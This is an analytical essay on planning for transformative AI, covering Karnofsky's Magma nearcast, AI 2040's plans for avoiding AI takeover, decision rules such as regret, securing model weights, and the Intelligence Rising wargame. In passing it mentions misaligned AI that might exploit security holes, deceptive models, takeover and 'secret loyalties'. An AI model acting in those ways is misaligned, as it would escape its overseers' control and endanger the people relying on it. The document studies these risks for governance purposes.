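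Some of the moves still make sense without the assumption. Even a selfish company wants to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product, and the rest of the world benefits if it succeeds. Publishing evidence about misalignment is useful whoever does it, although a company with a product to sell may publish only the reassuring results.

Other moves become worrying. A merger of the leading laboratories eases the race, but it also gives more power to whoever runs the merged company. Sharing research only with "cautious" laboratories could become a way to exclude competitors. The advice to stay ahead is the most easily abused, since every company in a race can see itself as Magma and its rivals as the careless developers it has to beat. If three companies all follow Karnofsky's advice on this basis, they will produce the race he wants to avoid.

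IAIA's flexibility has a similar problem. Karnofsky mostly pictures an agency with no fixed rules for how it must respond to particular events. Good officials could use this freedom to deal with surprises. But a captured or frightened agency could call for a cyberattack on weak evidence, and objectors would have no rule to cite.

### Two forecasts for the same company

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a co-author published a long response to Karnofsky's nearcast. They accepted its set-up and estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland put it at 25% and his co-author at 56%. Lifland was 90% confident that his estimate would fall between 10% and 50% if he spent a few months thinking about nothing else. His co-author's equivalent range was 42–78%.

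Lifland thought Magma would eventually need an AI that humanity could safely put in charge, and would probably need a new theoretical insight to build one. He guessed that Karnofsky put the chance of success near 50%, and that his own figure was lower because he had less faith in improvised solutions and in people's ability to train deception out of a model. His co-author thought alignment might be fairly easy, and would settle for an AI that does what its operators intend.

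They also wanted to know how much doubling the work on AI risk would help, but found it easier to imagine half the talent disappearing. Lifland thought this would reduce the chance of success by a relative 3% (range 0.5–10%), and his co-author said 0.4% (range 0.1–2%). On Lifland's figures, losing half the field would lower Magma's chance from 25% to about 24.3%. He thought most of the variation came from how hard alignment is, which nobody controls.

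So two people can agree on every assumption in a scenario and still differ by a factor of two about how it ends. This need not change which move they think is best, because only the differences between the risks affect the choice. Adding 0.4 to all three risks in the waiting model raises them to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, but waiting is still better whenever *q* is below two thirds. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore give the laboratory the same advice if they agree about how much a year's work would reduce the risk. The disagreement about effort is more relevant to this question than the disagreement about survival, and it is wider, with one estimate more than seven times the other.

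They suggested that the leading laboratories agree in advance to deploy whichever system is best aligned, no matter who built it, which could conflict with Karnofsky's advice to stay ahead. The developer that works hardest on alignment may not end up with the best-aligned system, because luck matters too. In their toy model, a firm that puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival still has about a 30% chance of concluding, after testing its system, that the future would go better with the rival's. To honour the agreement, the firm would have to be willing to let a competitor take the gains from deployment.

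### Plans that need different amounts of political will

Magma's best moves also depend on how much others are willing to do. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will is available, and labelled them A to D. He also co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's story in which America and China delay superintelligence. It compares plans under the same letters.

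Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto (2026) reports these estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives, along with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening. The third column shows the time between AI that can automate programming and AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | What happens | Time | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
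|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | America and China slow down together and check on each other | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages Chinese projects and spends its longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | America buys time with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
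| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The comparison has no score for plan S, an indefinite halt. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

The head of a laboratory can move from plan D to plan C in this table by herself, but C+ and B require her government to act, and A also requires the Chinese government to act. An adviser who describes only plan A tells her nothing she can do on the path the authors think most likely. But aiming only at what she controls would also be a mistake, because on Lifland's figures, moving from D to C raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 points, while moving from D to A raises it by 47. An effort to bring about plan A is therefore worth more than an effort to bring about plan C if it is at least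 a third as likely to succeed.

Plan C resembles Magma's situation, in which a cautious company has roughly a year to spare. Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in the earlier exercise, and he gives plan C a 40% chance of avoiding AI takeover. He may have become more hopeful, but the second question is also narrower, because AI could cause an existential catastrophe without taking over.

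Plan B shows how a plan can change as people carry it out. It is meant to use the longer lead for safety, but according to Hamamoto, the authors fear that a government would keep the sabotage and drop the slowdown. America would then face most of the dangers of the race and a greater risk of war.

### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story because, in its view, many policies fail when someone tries to describe them working. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, calls this test scenario scrutiny. Someone proposing a policy writes a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, scenario scrutiny tests a single plan.

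One proposal is that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In the scenario, AI takes over office work and the displaced workers retrain for manual jobs. But millions of automated researchers are also at work, some of them on robotics. Once their robots can do manual work, those jobs disappear too. The proposal assumes that AI is like earlier machines, which could not also do the workers' next jobs.

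Legal liability for AI developers fails for a different reason. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has a model that makes its research 50 times faster, but it doesn't know whether the model is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. It can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose the lead. The AI Futures Project points out that a liability law passed the year before would do little to resolve this dilemma. The project accepts that liability deals with other problems, such as criminals who misuse AI, but suggests asking how likely the scenario is in which the policy matters, and how much the writer had to contrive the story to reach it.

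Writers also have to ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Two governments that sign a safety agreement would probably still prefer to win the race, so a plausible story has to explain why neither cheats. One reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, provided its author argues that he probably will.

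The project treats the test as a minimum requirement for considering a plan. The test is better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones, because a talented writer can make a weak plan sound convincing and people tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. It therefore works best when someone who dislikes the plan can ask what happens next.

### Plan A under its own test

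Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes plan A as essentially an arms control deal. In the story, America proposes it to China in 2029. Major owners and suppliers of computing equipment declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Companies may keep running existing models but must stop training new ones. Research resumes in 2030 under joint rules and pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. From 2040, it moves carefully towards superintelligence.

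Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the authors tried to keep the scenario plausible. America makes good decisions by assumption, but every other country follows its own interests, even when that means thwarting America. China agrees to the deal because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Since neither side trusts the other, the deal has to be worth having even for a country that expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

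Working through the story changed the plan. In an early draft, the two countries agreed to a pause before anyone had developed much of the technology for checking compliance. This gap prompted a revision that added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, and verification moved up the list of policies to support now.

The length of the delay caused another difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, explains in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the world will keep building chips during a pause. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster than before. Plan A therefore needs a way to get rid of the new data centres. In the story, China builds its new ones in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, China would destroy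 its centres before America and Canada could seize them, and America would do the same to its centres in Mongolia.

A deal that lasts too long is also dangerous. Arms control agreements tend to decay, and Alexander assumes that China would hide about 1.5% of its computing power for a secret military project. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the two countries have to finish what they want to do before then. This calculation is one of the less certain parts of the plan. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

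The deal's verification scheme may be more plausible than its politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deal attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept America decisively ahead would look to Beijing like containment. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government so afraid of its AI companies wouldn't nationalize them, which would be simpler and probably popular.

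Much of the agreement also depends on bargaining. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, countries ban a training practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Inspections let each country see what the others are doing, but the strongest countries could still block a rule they disliked.

The scenario can reasonably assume, up to a point, that America acts wisely, because a recommendation has to leave its reader free to follow it. Similarly, the British officials who wrote scenarios for testing policies left their own government's response blank. But America consists of a president, a Congress, several companies and many voters, each with their own interests, and the scenario works only if most of them cooperate at once, so it makes Karnofsky's assumption of good actors on a larger scale.

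The authors do not claim that the plan is likely or safe. Hamamoto gives their odds of it happening as 3–15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% even if the plan does happen, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, he has also changed his mind about where to begin, and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow both. In effect, he would start with something like plan C+, which needs no foreign government's consent, and use it to make plan A easier to reach.

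## From best moves to common action points

Kokotajlo suggests that America regulate its own companies first, which would be useful even if plan A failed. The rules would provide some extra time even if China never matched them, and they would become the start of a deal if it did. After working out good moves in many scenarios, Karnofsky looks for actions like this one that are worth taking in several of them.

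Given a fixed set of scenarios and an actor with a stated goal, an action is a common action point if the actor does appreciably better in many of those scenarios by adding it to whatever else it would do. The analyst has to decide what "many" and "appreciably" mean, preferably before she sees the results. For example, she might require a gain of at least one point on a ten-point scale in at least four scenarios out of five. A preparation also counts if it makes a useful move possible or easier later.

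People who say that an action "works across the scenarios" may mean that it is the best action in most scenarios, that it is acceptable in all of them, that it never falls far short of the best action available, or that it does best on average. These criteria can favour different actions.

### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a government wants to avoid a catastrophe and, if it safely can, to enjoy the benefits of transformative AI soon. The leading laboratory, which is fairly cautious, is on its territory. The government can help the laboratory protect its model weights from thieves, or broker an agreement among laboratories to slow down together. It can also persuade the leader to pledge a pause whatever the others do, or help the leader go faster. It doesn't know which of four scenarios it is in:

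- **Long lead:** the leader is far ahead of everyone else.
- **Careful rivals:** several laboratories are close together, and all are cautious.
- **Careless rival:** the leader's nearest rival is close behind and takes few precautions.
- **Safe AI:** AI is much safer than people feared, whoever builds it.

These invented scores, out of 10, show how well each action serves the government's goal:

| | Long lead | Careful rivals | Careless rival | Safe AI |
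|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| **Agreement** | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| **Pause pledge** | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Speeding up the leader** | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The pledge does very well when the leader has time to spare and very badly when a careless rival can overtake the leader. Speeding up has nearly the opposite pattern. Security helps in every scenario but is never the best move, so an analyst who recorded only the best move in each scenario and then looked for repeats would miss it. She has to record every move that would help, as Karnofsky did for Magma.

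The four rules give these results:

| | Scenarios where it is best | Lowest score | Worst regret | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| **Agreement** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| **Pause pledge** | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.25 |
| **Speeding up the leader** | 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

Speeding up is the best action in the most scenarios, but counting scenarios is a poor way to choose because it leaves out the margins. Speeding up scores one point more than security when there is a careless rival, but five points less in each of the two scenarios where speeding up does badly. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. If she split "careful rivals" into a race between two laboratories and a race among five, the agreement would probably be best in both and would tie with speeding up in the count, even though nothing about the world had changed.

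A robust action does acceptably well in every scenario. Which actions qualify depends on the minimum score the government accepts. Only security qualifies at 5, nothing qualifies at 6, and both security and the agreement qualify at 3. The economist Herbert Simon called a similar habit "satisficing", or looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

Regret is the gap between an action's score in a scenario and the best score anyone could have got there. If *v*(*a*, *s*) is the score of action *a* in scenario *s*, the regret of *a* in *s* is

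max over *b* of *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*),

where *b* runs through all the available actions. With careful rivals, for example, security scores 6 and the agreement scores 9, so the regret of choosing security is 3. Its worst regret is 4, in the scenario where AI is safe and the government could have had a 9 by speeding up. Each of the other actions has a worse worst case, so a government that wants to limit its regret should choose security.

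The last rule, expected value, weights each score by the probability of its scenario. The averages in the table treat the four scenarios as equally likely, and security has the highest. If the probability that AI is safe is *p*, and the other three scenarios share the rest equally, security has an expected score of (20/3)(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, and speeding up has (11/3)(1 − *p*) + 9*p*. Speeding up is better when 4*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 3/7 (about 43%).

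The informal survey that Karnofsky cited suggests that people who study AI risk disagree far more than it would take to put them on both sides of that line. If they each calculated expected value, some would choose to secure the leader and others to speed it up. Under the regret rule they would all make the same choice, because the rule ignores their probabilities. That makes it easier for a committee to agree, but it discards useful information if any of their estimates are well informed.

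### What a fifth scenario changes

Suppose somebody points out that the leading models might be openly released. In that scenario, security scores 1, because people could download the models without stealing them. The agreement scores 7, because it could stop further releases. The pledge scores 2 and speeding up scores 3.

No action now scores 5 or more in every scenario. Security's worst regret rises to 6 while the agreement's stays at 5, so the regret rule now favours the agreement. This holds however unlikely open release is, as long as it is on the list of scenarios. Expected value changes gradually with the probability of open release. If the original four scenarios remain equally likely relative to one another, the agreement overtakes security only when that probability exceeds one in nine.

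Counting how often a move ranks first and taking plain averages therefore both depend on how an analyst divides her scenarios. Splitting one scenario into two identical ones can change either result, but it leaves a move's lowest score and worst regret the same. A single new scenario can still overturn a result based on those two measures, so anyone who uses them has to look hard for such a scenario.

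Regret also depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose the government could sabotage the careless rival, with a score of 10 in that scenario and 0 in all the others. Sabotage would be a poor choice, because its worst regret is 9. But it raises the best possible score against a careless rival to 10, so the agreement's regret in that scenario rises from 5 to 7, while security's worst regret is still 6. Adding an option that the government will reject has made security the best choice again under this rule.

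*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists other faults that the statistician L. J. Savage found in his own rule. The rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by fifty, and members can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take each future. Savage meant it as a rule of thumb for cases where people are vague about the probabilities and some option is tolerable to everyone even at its worst.

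### Actions in combination

The table also makes the government choose one action, when it could take several. It could not sensibly combine a pause with speeding up, but it could pay for security and broker an agreement. Suppose the pair would score as follows:

| | Long lead | Careful rivals | Careless rival | Safe AI | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security and agreement together** | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
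| **What security adds to the agreement** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **What the agreement adds to security** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Security and the agreement together score at least 6 in every scenario, which no single action does. Both are common action points by the standard suggested earlier, a gain of at least one point in four scenarios out of five. Security meets this standard in every scenario, and the agreement fails to meet it only when there is a careless rival, who would not sign.

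The amount an action adds to others can differ greatly from its score alone. With careful rivals, security scores 6 by itself but adds only 1 once the laboratories have agreed to slow down. With open release, security scores at most 1 by itself but adds 2 if an agreement stops the releases, because there is then something to steal again.

The government should also compare these gains with their costs. An action that adds one point in every scenario may be a better choice than one that adds three, if it costs a tenth as much. Karnofsky came to think of his own recommendations in roughly this way. He describes them as a "playbook", a set of actions that might each help, rather than a plan that works only if every part succeeds. He groups them into alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that are both successful and careful, and information security. For each group, he considers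 how much both a small improvement on the present situation and a great success would help.

### Why theft spoils so many plans

Information security was Karnofsky's first common action point. In an appendix to *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, he writes that it seemed extremely hard and extremely important across a broad range of the scenarios behind his flowchart. This observation helped lead to a 2019 post on careers in information security, so he must have done some of the exercise more than two years before recommending it to others.

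A flowchart for the deployment problem would presumably branch on whether the developer can trust its system and how close its rivals are, with each answer leading to a different plan. A common action point is a step that appears on many of the branches. Security is one, because theft of the model's weights could undermine many of the plans.

A laboratory that spends an extra year on alignment is relying on nobody else deploying a similar system in that time. Someone who stole the system could deploy it within weeks. In the waiting model, the laboratory's best move would change from waiting to building at once if a theft raised its chance of being overtaken from 0.5 to 0.8.

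An agreement among laboratories has a similar weakness, because it would not bind someone who stole a model. The members would then have to choose between keeping their promises and responding to a new competitor that has one of their own models. If they merged instead, as Karnofsky suggests they might, one break-in could expose all their work.

Using the system only internally does not remove the risk of theft either, and the stolen weights might be a helpful-only version. Magma's later plan, to stay ahead with a system it has learned to trust, fails if others can copy the system and retrain it for their own purposes. If governments ordered a halt, the existing models would still be on servers, where they could be stolen.

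All these plans assume that a careful developer decides when and how to use the system, but if the system is stolen, somebody else decides. Security is therefore mainly a condition for many other plans, which explains why it could recur so often without ever being the best move. Karnofsky also gives Magma a second reason to invest in security, since the same defences may help to contain a misaligned system that tries to exploit security holes.

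Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in the 2019 post that they expected theft to raise the odds that a malicious or careless group deploys transformative AI first. They also expected it to intensify races, leaving less time for alignment research and testing. They called this a common view among people who had studied the subject for several years, though these people disagreed about the details and the size of each risk. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the group was small and Muehlhauser was Karnofsky's close colleague.

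*What AI companies should do*, a later list of recommendations, also calls for extremely strong security for weights and code. It covers what a responsible company should do even if no other company does, because the gain in safety is worth the loss in competitiveness. The agreement in the table could not be on such a list, because it has no value until someone else joins.

Security may not help in every scenario. It protects whoever has the weights, so it helps only if that developer is at least as careful as the people who might steal them. Secrecy can also worsen a race, since a laboratory that knew its rivals were far behind would have less reason to hurry. But a laboratory can guard its weights closely and still tell others how far it has got. The risk of worsening a race is therefore a reason to be selective about what to keep secret, but it does little to weaken the case for protecting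 weights.

Agreements need a similar mixture of secrecy and openness, because each laboratory will want evidence that the others are keeping their word. Zabel and Muehlhauser mention cryptographic methods that might let a project prove something about itself, such as how it is using its computing power, without revealing anything else. If these methods work, security experts would also make agreements easier to reach, and the two actions would support each other even more than they do in the invented scores.

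### From a move to a preparation

In a scenario, the laboratory's move is to keep its model's weights safe for a year while it works on alignment. Deciding to do this when the year begins is not enough, because a large AI model passes through many people's laptops, rented computers and other companies' software, any of which can let an intruder in.

Finding the people takes time too. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for one full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. It still had not found one when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their post in 2019. Good candidates could manage large teams elsewhere for six- or seven-figure salaries, and the job did not fit any standard description. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was already demand for about 3 to 15 such people in work on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, and that demand would probably exceed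 25 within ten years.

According to a summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, defences strong enough to stop a determined leading state could take five years of research and development. Karnofsky gave Magma 6 to 24 months. If both figures are about right, a company that starts working on security when it first sees it is close to transformative AI will finish at least three years late.

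This delay is the main reason to look for common action points. A laboratory can announce a pause in a day, so it can wait until it knows what situation it is in. But an action that takes five years has to begin before anyone knows which scenario will come true, so it should be useful in many of them. For each move in a scenario, the analyst should compare how long the move takes to become possible with how much warning the actor would get. If the warning is shorter, she should look for the part of the work that has to start now.

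The part that starts now may look quite different from the move itself. Karnofsky's nearcast implied several such pairs:

| Move in the scenario | Preparation beforehand |
|---|---|
| Keep thieves from copying the weights | Build strong defences and pay people to try to break them |
| Share dangerous findings with cautious rivals only | Draw up legal terms for sharing with trusted competitors but not the public |
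| Hold back a result that would excite careless developers | Set up an internal process for deciding what to publish |
| Ask a government to stop a dangerous project | Get to know the right officials, and develop ways to tell how dangerous a system is |

Making a move early can be worse than preparing for it. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that work towards an agency like IAIA should arguably have begun already, but he didn't want anyone to push for an actual regulator yet. He wanted people to work out how global monitoring might work and to gain experience collecting information from several laboratories. A regulator without a reliable test for dangerous systems might stop the wrong projects and lose the reputation it would need later.

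Some preparations are practice. Karnofsky suggested that laboratories start deciding case by case what to publish, instead of publishing everything, as a university might, or nothing. He expected their first attempts to be clumsy. Starting early lets them make mistakes on minor results before they have to decide whether to publish one that would show everybody how to build a virtual scientist.

### Coordination and rules on publishing

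Karnofsky's other early candidates, channels for coordination and rules on publishing, are less clear cases than security. A channel between laboratories is valuable among cautious rivals, but a laboratory could tip off a careless rival through it. Its value therefore depends on its purpose, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's distrust of coordination for its own sake. Two laboratories that have agreed how to warn each other about a failed alignment method can use that agreement in most scenarios without disclosing how to build anything.

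Rules on publishing help whenever a careless developer could learn from a careful one. They do little good if AI is safe and may do some harm by slowing useful research. A rule can limit this harm by treating safety findings, which Karnofsky thinks Magma should share, differently from results such as a cheaper way to train a powerful model. Many results will fall between these two cases, and for those the rule can do little more than establish who decides.

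Both candidates cost much less than a programme to keep out a major power's intelligence services, so they may be worth including in the preparations even if they help in fewer scenarios.

Karnofsky's list has grown a great deal. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he named 39 concrete projects he was excited to see. One was to stop anyone from building a model with "secret loyalties" to somebody other than its apparent owner. He argued that work on AI risk, once frustrating and short of feedback, now offered many well-defined tasks. The hard part is choosing among so many projects, and counting the scenarios in which each one helps will not settle the choice.

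### Robust decision making

Analysts in other fields have developed more formal versions of this search. Much planning looks for whatever suits a best estimate of the future. Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed, is instead meant for "deep uncertainty", where experts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. The AI deployment problem involves all three kinds of uncertainty.

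The method replaces a handful of written stories with a computer model that can generate hundreds or millions of cases. Each case combines one set of assumptions about the world with one strategy, like a cell in the government's table. The analyst proposes a strategy that seems to have small regret in most futures, and the computer searches for futures in which that strategy does badly. If the computer finds any, the analyst can change the strategy or accept the weakness, and the search begins again. Adding open release to the government's table was one round of this process, done by hand.

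Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, measured by several different sets of values. Using several sets of values is useful in AI because a laboratory and a government may want different things. They also describe relative regret, which divides regret by the best result available. Losing $100 matters more to most people when they could have earned $200 than when they could have earned $1 million.

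They prefer to bring in probabilities late, once the analysis has reduced the number of important uncertainties. The analyst then asks how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the government's table, the conclusion changed at a probability of 3/7 for safe AI and 1/9 for open release. People who disagree about the exact chance of open release might still agree that it is above 1/9.

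In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) use sustainable development over the 21st century as their worked example. No fixed strategy proved robust, so they turned to strategies that change with events. The most successful included a "safety valve", meant to ensure that emissions are cut without the cuts becoming too expensive. They then looked for the futures in which this strategy did worst and compared it there with the best alternative. Someone who rejects the strategy can then see what they would have to believe about the future to be right.

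This is much harder to do for AI. The sustainability study could use a computer model that connected population, economic growth and pollution. Nobody has a comparable model of laboratories, their rivals and misaligned AI that deserves much trust. The nearest thing is Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet about which country leads in AI, which Karnofsky thought too brittle to rely on. Ten good stories may be more useful than a million cases from a bad model. The search for failures works with stories too, and needs only a colleague who is willing to look for ones in which the favoured plan fails.

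Robustness also suits some actors better than others. Lempert and colleagues point out that people unhappy with their present position, such as entrepreneurs seeking great wealth, may care most about the few futures in which they could make large gains. A laboratory that is far behind may think the same way. Its managers could see a strategy that is acceptable in every future as a guarantee of staying behind, so they may reject a common action point that the leading laboratory finds obvious.

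### Plans that change with events

James Dewar and others developed assumption-based planning at RAND, and the US Army has used it. Planners start with an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on, and ask which could fail. According to Lempert and colleagues, they then add shaping actions to influence which future comes about, hedging actions to limit the damage if a bad one does, and signposts, which are events that would show they need to change course.

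The government's security plan depends on the assumption that leading models stay private. A shaping action would be to persuade developers not to release their most capable models. A hedge would be to strengthen the defences of hospitals and power stations, in case everyone gets those models anyway. The signpost could be the gap between the best open models and the best private ones. This method adds to the search for common action points by recording why each action is on the list, so that the government notices when the reason no longer holds.

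Marjolijn Haasnoot and others developed adaptive pathways for managing water in the Netherlands, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Planners work out under what conditions each measure will stop being good enough, and which measures could then replace it. They draw the results as a map of branching routes, like a metro map. A dyke might be enough until the sea rises by a certain amount, after which planners can raise the dyke or switch to another measure. An action that scores poorly in some scenarios may still be an excellent first step if it leaves good routes open.

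Planners using this method must also think about when to switch. Suppose open models are nine months behind the private ones, the gap shrinks by one month every two months, and security stops being worthwhile when the gap reaches three months. The government then has a year, and if an agreement takes a year to negotiate, the talks must begin now, while security still seems to be working well. If the government waited for a signpost set at three months, it would start the talks a year late.

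Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can pretend to plan flexibly in order to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. A laboratory that promises to "reassess" its safety measures as its models improve may be doing this, unless it has said beforehand which result would make it stop.

Being inflexible can even be an advantage. Lempert and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two drivers speeding towards each other, where the winner is the one who swerves second. If a laboratory announces that it will give up its pause as soon as a rival gets close, a rival that wants the race to resume can restart it by getting close. A pledge without that condition gives the rival less influence, but it leaves the laboratory in a bad position if the rival turns out to be careless.

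## Exercises in which players race to build advanced AI

A laboratory that announces a conditional pause is betting on how its rivals will respond. An analyst working alone has to make up that response, and can take a week over each move. In a tabletop exercise, other people play the rivals, and a facilitator tells everyone the results of their decisions. The players have their own aims, come up with moves the analyst would not have considered, and must decide before the round ends.

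In the waiting model, the analyst chose a value for *q*, the chance that a rival deploys first, whereas in a game *q* depends on what a rival player decides, partly in response to what the laboratory does. Players also make blunders that few people would write into a scenario, such as signing the wrong draft of a treaty.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began Intelligence Rising in 2017 as an unstructured role-play and gave it rules in 2019. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the game as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules and reports lessons from 43 games.

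Usually, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, during which a team divides its research effort among AI projects and may take two policy actions. These actions can be anything the players think of, but with only two, a government has to choose between, say, helping its party win an election and negotiating a treaty. The teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out the results together. A team can also keep an action or a research project secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it in private.

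Teams do research to move up a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries depend on which. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, roughly what Muehlhauser means by transformative AI. New products along the way create "concerns", or harmful side effects, which players can try to deal with.

Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. These scores help determine whether an action succeeds, often with a roll of the dice. A team that builds transformative AI must also roll to find out whether it is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

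Players can see from the scores how much cyber power China has, but the facilitator has to decide what happens if an American president orders the army to occupy Alphabet's headquarters.

### One game from start to finish

Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor of business analytics who helped design the game, ran an online session for five players, and he and several of the players published accounts of it. The person playing China had played before and expected the others, who shared an interest in AI safety, to want a happy ending. This player planned to take advantage of that, and from the first turn spent heavily on secret actions to build up China's cyber power while talking in public about safe AI. A team would win outright if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a full round.

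The American team wanted everyone to stop making AI more capable. Talks continued despite a clash off Taiwan in which each side sank one of the other's ships, and after six years of game time the four teams signed the Singapore Agreement. Under it, America would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. But the agreement did not bind companies that nobody was playing, and they continued their research. China's player, asked to post a new draft quickly, also left out a line committing China to renounce hacking and give up a point of cyber power, and the American who signed the draft did not notice.

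China then nearly won the game through its lead in cyber power. The Americans told Alphabet that they would ignore its research into cyber weapons, which the agreement forbade. Alphabet's player reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research, and used the opportunity to pursue human-level AI instead. The player did this openly because they had not understood how secret moves worked. By then the Americans had used both their actions for the turn. One American player had about two minutes to ask whether the army could seize the company, but thought of it too late.

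In one exercise, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and Alphabet, left with almost no researchers, failed to build the system. America retaliated with nuclear weapons but still lost. China spent years checking its own system, and a roll of a ten-sided die determined that it was safe. China then used it to establish communist rule over the world.

Alphabet's reasoning shows the bias towards going first that Karnofsky warned about. An analyst would probably have foreseen the trouble with outside companies, but would be very unlikely to have made the plot depend on a line missing from a second draft. But the collapse began with the game's rule that a team wins by holding a three-point lead for two years. No real country wins that way, and without the rule the Americans would have had less reason to let Alphabet cheat. One American player later regretted not seeing sooner that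 a Chinese victory was better than everybody losing, and asked for a version of the game that all the teams could win together.

### What recurred in 43 games

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Five, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The others were for existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks, insurers and AI companies, and usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. About half the games were in Britain, and none of the in-person games was in China.

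The study reports the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. To refresh their memories, a fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a document containing the forms that facilitator had filled in. The facilitators listed their answers separately, then worked together to sort them into groups. Phrases in the study such as "most games" or "quite a few" are therefore usually impressions rather than counts.

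They had agreed to ask what policymakers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. They want policymakers to know, among other things, that AI could cause upheaval well before it becomes transformative, that very few companies and governments have much power to steer it, and that governments will keep falling behind unless they slow the technology down or prepare for what is coming.

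Teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games, and these agreements were fragile. Once teams had signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put a lot of work into verification, but at least one team with substantial research capacity usually tried it. Talks that began in the last turns mostly failed. The facilitators think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and agreeing on rigorous verification, although even then the players typically had to roll the dice at the end.

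Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that games often went better when players paused development before anyone reached human-level AI. But no team that had a transformative system ready ever held back, even though in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the choice of delaying deployment because of safety concerns. This choice is the closest the study comes to Karnofsky's laboratory deciding whether to wait a year, and the result is discouraging because many of the players knew the arguments for caution well. It may exaggerate the problem, though, because a team that waits on the last turn may lose, while a real company that waits still has the next year.

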